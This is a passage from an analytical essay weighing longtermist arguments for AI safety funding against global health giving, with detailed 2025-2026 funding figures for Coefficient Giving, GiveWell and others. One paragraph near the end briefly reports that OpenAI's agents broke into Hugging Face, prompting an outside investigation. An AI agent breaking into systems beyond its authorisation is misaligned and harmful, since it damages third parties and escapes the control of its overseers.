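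The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the maximum the Earth could support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that, if they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Counting future people would then make preventing extinction around four times as valuable as counting only people alive today. That is a useful gain, but errors in estimating a grant's effect could easily cancel it.

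### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists mostly reply that the risk won't stay high. On what they call the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it, and if it survives the next few centuries it will be much safer. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, and calculates what cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth:

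| Length of the dangerous period, at 20% risk per century | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

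Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and so reduce the risk, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a reduction of many thousandfold. The economic argument is better. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model behind this argument treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once a risky technology exists, halting technological progress isn't safe either. Further progress can lower the total risk, because it brings solutions sooner and makes societies willing to pay more for safety. That is a reason to think the risk could fall, though societies may still spend much less on safety than they should.

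Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to funders of AI safety, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period. Carl Shulman makes this case in a comment quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*. He argues that AI that does what people want could stop AI that doesn't, that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and that settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth.

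*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that this version of the argument may need. They include claims that aligned AI could solve every other existential risk and that the long future would be good. Bernard doesn't give them probabilities, but thinks it reasonable to doubt that they are all true. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all 18 being true would be about 2%. Many of them would probably be true or false together, so the real figure could be well above 2%.

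Supporters reply that 2% is plenty. In the blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that a world saved from one catastrophe would avoid the others until then. The combined chance is 1%, which makes preventing extinction 100 times less valuable. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, $100 of AI work would still be worth one life, 40 times as much as $100 of bednets. AI work would still match bednets if the combined chance were one in 4,000.

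This is a good reply to Thorstad's simple model, which gives a long and safe future almost no chance. It doesn't help with the other guess, about how much a dollar lowers the risk. A commenter on the post also noted that donors now have to believe that AI is dangerous, that good AI would remove nearly all the other dangers, and that people would then choose to grow to a very large population. The commenter thought many donors would find this much less attractive than the original argument. Bentham's Bulldog also relies on a small chance of as many as 10^52 future people, or even infinitely many. With numbers that large, almost any probability is enough to justify the spending, which worries critics of expected value.

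### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him tomorrow with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him and the expected value of the offer is 100 days, so by his own principles he should hand over the wallet. If he were more sceptical, the mugger could promise more.

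Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of something good enough to a modest benefit that is certain. Fanaticism can justify absurd gifts. Suppose a fundraiser offers a one in a quintillion chance of creating 10^45 good lives. The expected benefit is 10^27 lives, so a fanatical donor should give the fundraiser all the money that would have gone on bednets. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint. The stranger claims no magical powers and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

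Work on AI risk differs from a mugging in that the catastrophe itself may be fairly likely, even though the chance that a particular gift prevents it is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion would avert an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 or better, and observe that people take precautions against smaller risks, such as the one in a million chance of dying on a 500-mile drive. For an individual they suppose, more cautiously, that the same reduction costs $10 billion. A $10,000 gift then has a one in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, although they give it as one in 10 billion. They concede that few everyday decisions depend on chances that small. Voting in a large election may be an exception, and most people don't think voters are being fanatical.

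Hayden Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion. Wilkinson's forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The research has a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that although choosing the research looks foolish, every way of avoiding that choice is worse.

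One argument for favoring tiny chances of saving enormous numbers of lives uses a chain of gambles. The chain starts with saving 1,000 lives for certain. Each step reduces the chance of success by 1% and multiplies the number of lives by ten. Each step looks like an excellent trade, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the certain 1,000 lives to the last gamble must refuse some step, turning down any increase in lives, however large, to avoid a very slightly lower chance of success.

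Another argument concerns donors who avoid fanaticism by holding that extra lives matter less and less as the total good in the history of the world approaches some limit. On this view, how much the next life matters depends on how much good there has already been, including how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A donor might therefore have to consult an Egyptologist before choosing a charity, although no gift can affect anyone in ancient Egypt. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it.

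### Ignoring small chances and avoiding risk

Bradley Monton and others suggest treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The result can then depend on how spending is divided. If donors ignore chances below one in a million, a $1 billion AI programme with a one in 100,000 chance of success counts in full. If the cost is split into ten million gifts of $100, each gift has a one in a trillion chance of making the difference, so none of them counts. Under this rule, every donor would be right to refuse, even though the programme as a whole was worth funding. Donors could avoid this by judging the programme as a whole, but then they need a rule for which gifts belong together.

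Risk aversion doesn't give a clear answer either, because its effect depends on which future a person thinks is worst. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it strengthens their case, because people who dislike risk try hardest to avoid the worst outcomes, and extinction is one of them. But survival could lead to a very long and miserable future. Pettigrew has argued that a sufficiently risk-averse person might give that possibility so much weight that preventing extinction would look like a mistake.

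Many donors want a good chance that their own gift helps someone. Greaves and MacAskill think altruists should not want this, and should not want to avoid gambles whose odds nobody knows. Suppose you will win $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls. You may add a free bet that pays $100 on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from another urn known to be half black. Betting on the same draw looks riskier because you don't know the odds, but it guarantees you exactly $100. By analogy, a grant with very uncertain effects could still make the world's future less uncertain.

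The analogy is fair to donors who care only about outcomes. Others may think, as many people did in the cases about loyalty, that a near-certain chance to rescue a particular child creates an obligation that a share in a gamble doesn't. A drawback of that view is that if a large group of donors all chose the near-certain rescue, they could together leave a catastrophe more likely. A foundation that doesn't want to settle the matter can use worldview diversification, dividing its budget between outlooks.

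### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Every gift has effects that nobody can foresee. In 2016 Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about them. In the first kind, there is no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to make things better or worse overall. For example, delaying a driver by a minute may change which children are born and, centuries later, who governs a country, but these changes are no more likely to be good than bad. Greaves argued that such possibilities cancel out in an expected value calculation. The second kind, complex cluelessness, is harder to deal with because there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no reliable way to weigh them against each other.

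Gifts to health have this problem too. Saving children from malaria could make the future population larger or smaller, because parents often have fewer children when more of them survive. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be better for a poor country, the climate or later generations. Over several centuries, these effects could outweigh the 60 or so years of life that each child gains. Greaves and MacAskill leave them out of their bednet figure. They accept that bednets could turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, but think this unlikely. The problem is smaller for guide dogs and cataract surgery, because neither has much effect on how many people are born.

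Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That may be right, but Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI and the safety research that made chatbots commercially successful are reasons to take backfiring seriously. They also consider that medieval people who wanted to help the distant future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of bringing the scientific revolution forward. People today may be missing something as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the possibilities they know about, with some allowance for those they don't.

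Some philosophers think that with so little evidence a donor should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If some values in the range make AI work better than bednets and others make it worse, neither choice is definitely better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include both. To make AI work worse than bednets on their smallest estimate of the future, they lower both the chance of an AI catastrophe and the share of that risk that $1 billion removes to 0.001%, a combination they find unreasonable. Thorstad's constant risk has much the same effect without either assumption, because it reduces how much survival is worth.

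A donor who ignores every effect they can't assess still counts the children that bednets save in the next few years. For AI safety, they count only a possible benefit to people now alive and leave out the much larger benefit that depends on the next million years. This favours global health, but it needs a justification, because effects still matter when nobody can predict them. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list cluelessness, fanaticism and their cost-effectiveness figures as the weakest points in their case.

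### Which claims about AI risk need future generations

Much of the case for AI safety survives if all of this fails:

| Claim | Does it depend on counting future generations? |
|---|---|
| Governments should spend much more on preventing an AI catastrophe | No. The value they already put on their citizens' lives is enough |
| AI safety work does more good than bednets | Not if $1 billion cuts the risk by more than about 0.0025 points. Below that, yes |
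| AI safety work does thousands of times as much good as bednets | Yes, except on the most optimistic estimates of what grants achieve |
| A catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people | Yes |
| Delaying advanced AI by many years is worth the cures people would miss | Usually. For people alive today, a year's delay has to cut the risk by nearly 0.8 points, in Bostrom's model |

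Most of the disagreement between donors is about the second claim. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.001 points per $1 billion falls below the line, so a donor who accepts it would prefer AI work to bednets only if they also counted future generations. NunoSempere's median estimate puts AI work far ahead of bednets even for people alive today. Evidence about what safety grants achieve would therefore be more useful to both donors than a solution to Pascal's mugging.

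Even a successful argument for strong longtermism would leave largely open how much to spend. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the minimal version that the standard arguments support from more expansive versions, on which far more of society's resources should go to the long-run future. The minimal version can be true because so few people have funded this work that some excellent opportunities remain. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could cite only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on the problem. They weren't sure whether their thesis would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

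## Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million, and about a dozen other funders now support AI safety work. Funding for global health has also grown quickly. Either cause can rank first in the published totals for 2025, depending on whose money you count.

### Spending by cause in 2025

The widest count is by Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo from Giving What We Can to other organisations that evaluate charities or raise money for them. These organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. About half went to global health and about 30% to reducing catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. The share for catastrophic risks was about 20% in 2024.

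Moore gives separate percentages for Coefficient Giving, for GiveWell and for everyone else. Multiplying them by each total gives approximate amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Cause | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 350 | 490 | 200 | 1,040 |
| Catastrophic risks | 500 | 0 | 100 | 600 |
| Animal welfare | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Climate change | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |
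| Other or unclear | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Some of these amounts could be off by tens of millions of dollars, because Moore rounded the percentages, sorted the money with help from an AI model and hasn't published the underlying figures. Moore confirmed to a reader that the GiveWell column leaves out money that came from Coefficient Giving, so the columns shouldn't overlap.

GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes between February 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). (Elsewhere it quotes $418 million, which excludes gifts that donors made to particular charities on its advice.) Of the $427 million, 39% went to malaria, 12% to vaccination, 9% to malnutrition and 8% to water. The Against Malaria Foundation received $55 million.

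Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk money went to AI. Manifund, which itself funds AI safety projects, lists 189 grants worth $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund in 2025 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and another 43 worth $85 million from a more general fund for catastrophic risks. Other funders gave much less. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave about $60 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million in all. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of that went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

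### Why Davis and Robinson disagree

Davis's count in Jacobin covers Coefficient Giving alone. Of roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million to global health and development. Robinson told AFP that global health gets "much more money than AI". The table shows how the answer changes with the method of counting:

| What is counted for 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
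|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's published grants (Davis) | $150 million | $490 million |
| All of Coefficient Giving's money (Moore) | $350 million | $500 million |
| All funders (Moore) | $1,040 million | $600 million |
| All funders, with GiveWell's grants in place of its donations | $850 million | $600 million |

Most of the disagreement comes from whether GiveWell is included. Leaving it out removes nearly half of the health money but doesn't change the AI total.

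Davis also relied on the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects the grants funders have published. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. So Davis's total is at least $160 million short. Comparing Davis with Moore suggests that most of the missing money went to health and some to AI. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, which is more than the total of the published grants from its whole AI fund.

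Estimates of Coefficient's spending on global health can be too low or too high, depending on which grants are counted. Coefficient has separate funds for lead poisoning, air pollution, aid policy and research on vaccines and drugs, so a count of grants labelled "global health and development" may miss some of them. The broader label, "global health and wellbeing", also covers other causes. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants under that label, but they include campaigns for chickens in Europe and for new housing in California. If about $100 million went to farm animals, not much more than $300 million was left for people, and that still includes the housing grants. Moore's $350 million for global health may therefore be a little high.

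Adding Coefficient's grants to GiveWell's counts some money twice, because Coefficient funds part of what GiveWell recommends. Coefficient funded $128 million of GiveWell's grants in GiveWell's 2025 reporting year. Moore subtracts the overlap from GiveWell's total, while *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post that combines several funders' records, subtracts it from Coefficient's. Either method works for a combined total, but they give different figures for each organisation.

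Moore's $490 million for GiveWell also seems to measure donations, not grants. Donors other than Coefficient gave GiveWell $516 million that year, which leaves $493 million after its $23 million in running costs. GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money for that year's grants, so most of what it raised in 2025 was for spending later. GiveWell directed $427 million, or about $300 million without Coefficient's $128 million, which is why the last row of the table is lower.

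Davis is right about Coefficient Giving, and Robinson is right that global health received more money across the whole movement. But Robinson's "much more" overstates the gap in 2025, when health received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as all catastrophic risks together and perhaps twice as much as AI alone. The claim probably fits 2024 better, when catastrophic risks had a smaller share.

### What 2026 looks like so far

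Recent totals are even less reliable, because funders often publish grants months after making them. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants at roughly $195 million by doubling the total for the first half of the year, but the actual figure was $418 million.

The same problem affects AI grants in 2026. Manifund found that Coefficient's database left out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Without these grants, the database listed $287 million from Coefficient's AI and general catastrophic-risk funds at the start of November, an apparent fall from $409 million in 2025. Coefficient says it is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks this year.

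GiveWell expected its own grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in July, and much of that money will pay for GiveWell's grants, so adding the two figures would count some money twice.

One grant shows several ways to miscount the money. The $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a GiveWell grant from May 2026, but a press release from Coefficient Giving (2026) gives the shares as $212 million from Coefficient and $64 million from GiveWell. Part of Coefficient's share comes from the $1 billion. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) dates Coefficient's grant to August. The nets are for campaigns from 2027 to 2029, but GiveWell records the whole sum in the year it commits the money.

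Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026. The $1 billion for GiveWell and the $1 billion for catastrophic risks would use up all of that, leaving nothing for farm animals, housing or Coefficient's other health work, so at least one of the figures probably includes money that grantees will receive after 2026.

A rough forecast for the whole movement is about $1.4 billion for global health and $1.6 billion for catastrophic risks. The global health figure assumes that GiveWell makes $1 billion in grants, Coefficient's other health grants stay near $220 million and other organisations again give about $200 million. The catastrophic risk figure combines $1 billion from Coefficient with Manifund's estimates for other AI safety funders, which total about $600 million. With the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, those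 estimates would total about $850 million, but the foundation isn't part of the movement.

That would put catastrophic risks slightly ahead, but I wouldn't lean on the order.

Health is ahead again, at about $1.9 billion, if we count money pledged for health instead of grants made and GiveWell's other donors give as much as they did in 2025. By either count, the gap in 2026 probably won't be large enough to call "much more."

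### How large these sums are

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026), Berger says that Coefficient Giving was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025. Berger also says that $40 billion a year is less than 10% of American philanthropy, which implies that Americans give more than $400 billion a year. The movement's $2 billion, some of it from European donors, is less than 0.5% of that, and its spending on catastrophic risks is at most 0.15%.

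The charity Guide Dogs had an income of £156.4 million in 2024, or about $200 million at that year's exchange rate. That is a tenth of what the whole effective altruism movement directed in 2025, and nearly four times what GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation. Guide Dogs spent £113.0 million (about $145 million) on charitable activities, nearly as much as Coefficient's technical AI safety grants.

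The Against Malaria Foundation, the movement's best-known malaria charity, has raised $1.14 billion in total, which Guide Dogs would raise in under six years. Until 2026, British donors gave more to Guide Dogs each year than GiveWell sent to the foundation. The grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reversed that for 2026, since it is larger than a year of Guide Dogs' income.

### The money expected from AI companies

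These totals could soon look small. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic would have about $370 billion to give away (TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, more than 18 times what the movement directed in 2025.

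Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company's pledge would be worth $75 billion. But share prices can fall, and the founders' pledges aren't legally binding.

Nobody knows how much of this would reach global health. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the amount as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share given to philanthropy soon, and the share of that giving that goes to health and wellbeing. If the assets are worth $370 billion, donors give away 10% a year, and a fifth of that goes to health (a share made up for illustration), health gets $7.4 billion a year. If each of the three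 numbers is half as large, health gets about $0.9 billion a year.

Coefficient is already spending more because it expects health programmes to need time to grow, and it would rather fund the best ones now than leave them short until the new donors arrive. In July it called the $1 billion for GiveWell a one-off surge. Four months later, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. The total is now $4.5 billion over three years, so the increase no longer looks like a one-off.

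Some of the new donors have long supported global health. Moore mentions people at AI companies who have given through GiveWell for years, and says Dario Amodei took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student. Others will care mainly about AI. Moore thinks the new money may change how the movement divides its giving between causes, but doesn't predict which causes will gain.

### Whether the movement is funding itself

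Davis's main criticism is that AI safety money builds "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. Funders pay for conferences, think tanks and fellowships, and the people who take part are mostly effective altruists already. Davis also notes that Manifund recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after the collapse of FTX.

About half of the movement's money pays for things like bed nets, vaccines and clean water for people outside the movement. Coefficient's programme for careers and effective giving, which funds groups such as Giving What We Can, cost about $10 million in 2025 and has a budget of about $30 million for 2026. That is 1% to 1.5% of Coefficient's giving.

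The charge is stronger for AI safety, because the field is small and many of its researchers came through programmes that Coefficient funded, such as MATS. Malaria grants also go to malaria researchers, so funding specialists isn't corrupt in itself. The worry is that funders and grantees who know each other and share the same beliefs will be slow to notice when a line of work is failing. A count of AI safety grants to people outside the movement would help to settle this, but nobody seems to have published one.

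Financial ties to AI companies are a separate problem. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Macroscopic) also took part. All four now appear among the main funders of AI safety work, directly or through their foundations. According to the AFP article on eNCA, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to lead the opposition to them.

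An investor in an AI company may want it to be safe, but also has a reason to prefer research that makes its products more useful over rules that would slow it down. Coefficient responded to this concern in October 2026, saying that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default give all the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is unknown.

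This is a real safeguard for Coefficient's own investments, but it doesn't cover shares that individual donors hold privately. It also gives a malaria charity a financial interest in AI companies doing well. Future donors remain a problem because Coefficient is looking for new funders and many of the richest candidates work at Anthropic, which gives it a reason to avoid annoying them. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

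TNW raises a related worry that a crash in AI shares would also shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave of funding will come from AI shares.

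Berger argues that governments move too slowly to do this work and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. That is a good argument for philanthropy as a stopgap, but a weaker one for making it depend on AI shareholders. Some funders avoid that dependence. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million this year, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

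## Whether AI risk takes money from global health

AI work can take a growing share of a funder's grants without costing global health anything. Crowding out means that health receives less than it would have received if the AI work had not grown. Neither last year's health budget nor health's present share of the money can settle that. Suppose a funder gives $80 million to health and $20 million to AI work, and the AI work then grows. With invented numbers:

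| Where the extra AI money comes from | Health now | Health's share | Health if AI work had not grown in importance | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget stays at $100 million, and AI work rises to $50 million | $50 million | 50% | $80 million | $30 million |
| The budget doubles to $200 million, and the funder splits it equally | $100 million | 50% | $160 million | $60 million |
| A new donor who cares only about AI adds $100 million | $80 million | 40% | $80 million | None |

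When the budget doubles, global health gets more money than before but still loses out, because it would have received $160 million if it had kept its four-fifths share. The new donor reduces health's share the most but takes no money from it.

Nobody can observe how much global health would have received without spending on AI risk. The best evidence is what a funder planned to give and why it changed the plan. Coefficient Giving has explained both for most years since 2015.

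### The rules for moving money between causes

A funder that wants to do the most good with a fixed sum tries to equalise marginal returns across causes. If an extra dollar does more good in malaria than in air pollution, the funder moves money to malaria until an extra dollar does equal good in both, since returns fall as a cause gets more money. A funder that applied this rule to every cause at once could move its whole health budget to AI as soon as it became convinced that AI work does far more good.

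Coefficient limits such transfers through worldview diversification. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, and committed to putting significant resources behind each one it found highly plausible. One argument for this is that each worldview has diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. If ten times as much money does only twice as much good, putting the whole budget into the best worldview produces 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spreading it equally produces 5 + 9 = 14.

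That advantage disappears once the best worldview is nine times as good as the others. A funder who accepted NunoSempere's median estimate that AI safety is 150 times as cost-effective as bednets couldn't use this argument to keep funding bednets. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that such a gap would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

Its other argument is about fairness. Before knowing which of them would become rich, people with different values might agree that whoever did should also support the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. This argument doesn't depend on the worldviews being similarly cost-effective.

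In January 2018 Open Philanthropy applied the idea by dividing its capital into rough shares. It expected to put at least 50% into improving the long-term future, mostly by reducing catastrophic risks, and about 10% into "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Each share would have its own standard for judging grants. Open Philanthropy could still move extra money from other worldviews to one with an exceptional opportunity, as if under an agreement between them.

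So a promising new AI project doesn't automatically reduce GiveWell's funding, but setting the size of the shares determines how much AI gets. Within the health and wellbeing share, GiveWell competes for money with Coefficient's own work on lead poisoning, air pollution, farm animals and scientific research. In his 2026 letter, Berger says Coefficient Giving equalises returns within cause areas and sometimes across them, but still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions".

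### Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell

| Year | Allocation to GiveWell's recommendations | Main reasons given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $44 million | Pay for the most urgent needs, but leave room for other donors |
| 2016 | $50 million | Avoid a sudden change, despite a guess that saving the money would do more good |
| 2017 | about $90 million | The planned 10% share; includes grants to develop new programmes |
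| 2018 | $64 million | The 10% share |
| 2019 | $55 million | The same method |
| 2020 | $100 million | A new spending model, and the donors' wish to spend faster |
| 2021 | $300 million | Larger assets and many more good programmes |
| 2022 | $350 million, after a plan for $500 million | Assets fell by about 40% |
| 2023–25 | $100 million a year | Smaller assets, catastrophic risks, and competing health and wellbeing programmes |
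| 2026 | $175 million, raised to $1 billion | Larger assets, a new way of comparing grants, and expected new donors |

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) recommended that Good Ventures fund all of the most urgent needs ($24.9 million) or half of all the good opportunities (about $89 million), whichever was more. AI played no part in this figure. GiveWell feared that other donors would stop giving if one foundation filled every gap.

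A year later, Karnofsky (2016) brought AI into the reasoning in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. He estimated how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning money that the foundation saved and gave away at the very end. He imagined four ways it might do five times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. One was a large need for money in a field such as AI risk or pandemics, and the others concerned future generations, animals and possibilities nobody had thought of. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. That alone made the last dollar worth 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to the top charities.

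On that estimate, the foundation should have given GiveWell's charities almost nothing, whereas under its 2015 rule it should have given them as much as its budget allowed. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, about the same as the year before, because he distrusted his own unstable estimates. He also felt it would be wrong to give nothing to known ways of helping poor people in order to save for speculative projects. AI and the other possibilities may therefore have kept health giving from growing as early as 2016, though they did not reduce it.

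For the next few years, the 10% share set the amount. *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* (Karnofsky) reported about $90 million for 2017. *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky, 2018) explained that half of the share was a fixed percentage of each year's giving, while the foundation could spend the other half quickly or slowly. The same method produced $54.6 million in *2019 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky, 2019). By 2020, staff had built a model in which a range of budgets looked almost equally good, and they chose the top of the range because Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to spend faster (Karnofsky, 2020, *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*).

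The big increase came in 2021, when markets were high. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced $300 million, with tentative plans for $500 million in each of the next two years. GiveWell had found many more programmes worth funding, and Coefficient had raised the value it placed on saving lives compared with raising incomes.

After the stock market fell, Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, cut the $500 million to $350 million and explained why GiveWell's budget is the first to shrink when money is short. Coefficient scores grants on a scale where 1,000 means that a dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. The first $10 million for a bednet charity might score 1,100 and the next $10 million 1,000, because the charity can move on to another district where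 malaria is only slightly less common. The first $10 million for research on malaria treatments might score 2,000 and the next only 500, because there aren't enough researchers to hire. If Coefficient raises its threshold from 950 to 1,050, the bednet charity loses half its money, but the researchers lose nothing.

### How much of the 2023 cut was due to AI

The deepest cut is also the best evidence of crowding out. In *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, Berger and Oehlsen (2023) reduced the allocation to $300 million over three years. Their funding threshold had risen from about 1,150 to just over 2,000, for three reasons. Assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. Health and wellbeing would get less than they had expected, because the fall in assets, "events in the world" and growth in opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks had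 led them to reconsider how they divided money. They had also found better uses for money within health and wellbeing. GiveWell (2023) likewise attributed the smaller health and wellbeing budget to lower assets and "a shift in strategy toward opportunities in other areas".

The funder gave catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, as one of its reasons for giving less to health and wellbeing, but it didn't say how much of the reduction was due to them. If the tentative $500 million had shrunk only in line with assets, GiveWell would have received about $330 million in 2023. It got $100 million a year. The difference of about $230 million is a rough ceiling on how much funding GiveWell lost because of catastrophic risks, and the true figure was probably much lower.

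One reason is that GiveWell's budget should fall faster than assets do, as the bednet example shows. Another is that Berger and Oehlsen expected total health and wellbeing spending to stay near its 2021 level. GiveWell's allocation in 2021 was $300 million, so if the total stayed flat, most of what GiveWell lost went to other programmes in the same portfolio. Some of these, such as vaccine research and air quality work in South Asia, are also global health, though others, such as innovation policy, aren't. GiveWell also expected its other donors to give $421 million in 2024 and to cover its best programmes whatever Coefficient did.

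The loss was still serious. GiveWell had been preparing to raise $1 billion a year by 2025 and had to drop that forecast. It warned that programmes able to save a life for roughly $7,500 would go unfunded. At that price, each $100 million that didn't arrive would have saved about 13,000 lives.

### Why the money came back

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reversed part of the cut. Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023. GiveWell's other donors had given only $307 million in 2024, so more good programmes were short of money. The more important change was in how Coefficient compared GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates with its own. GiveWell's staff are more sceptical about research and policy grants, and Coefficient now gave their scepticism more weight, which raised its correction in GiveWell's favour from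 1.18 to 1.6. It also raised its estimate of the share of GiveWell's benefits that come through health from 50% to 77%, and it values health benefits 25% more highly than GiveWell does:

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 1.44

The new comparison made GiveWell's programmes look 44% better, although the programmes had not changed. If it is right, part of GiveWell's loss in 2023 came from a measurement error in comparing it with Coefficient's other health and wellbeing programmes, and not from AI.

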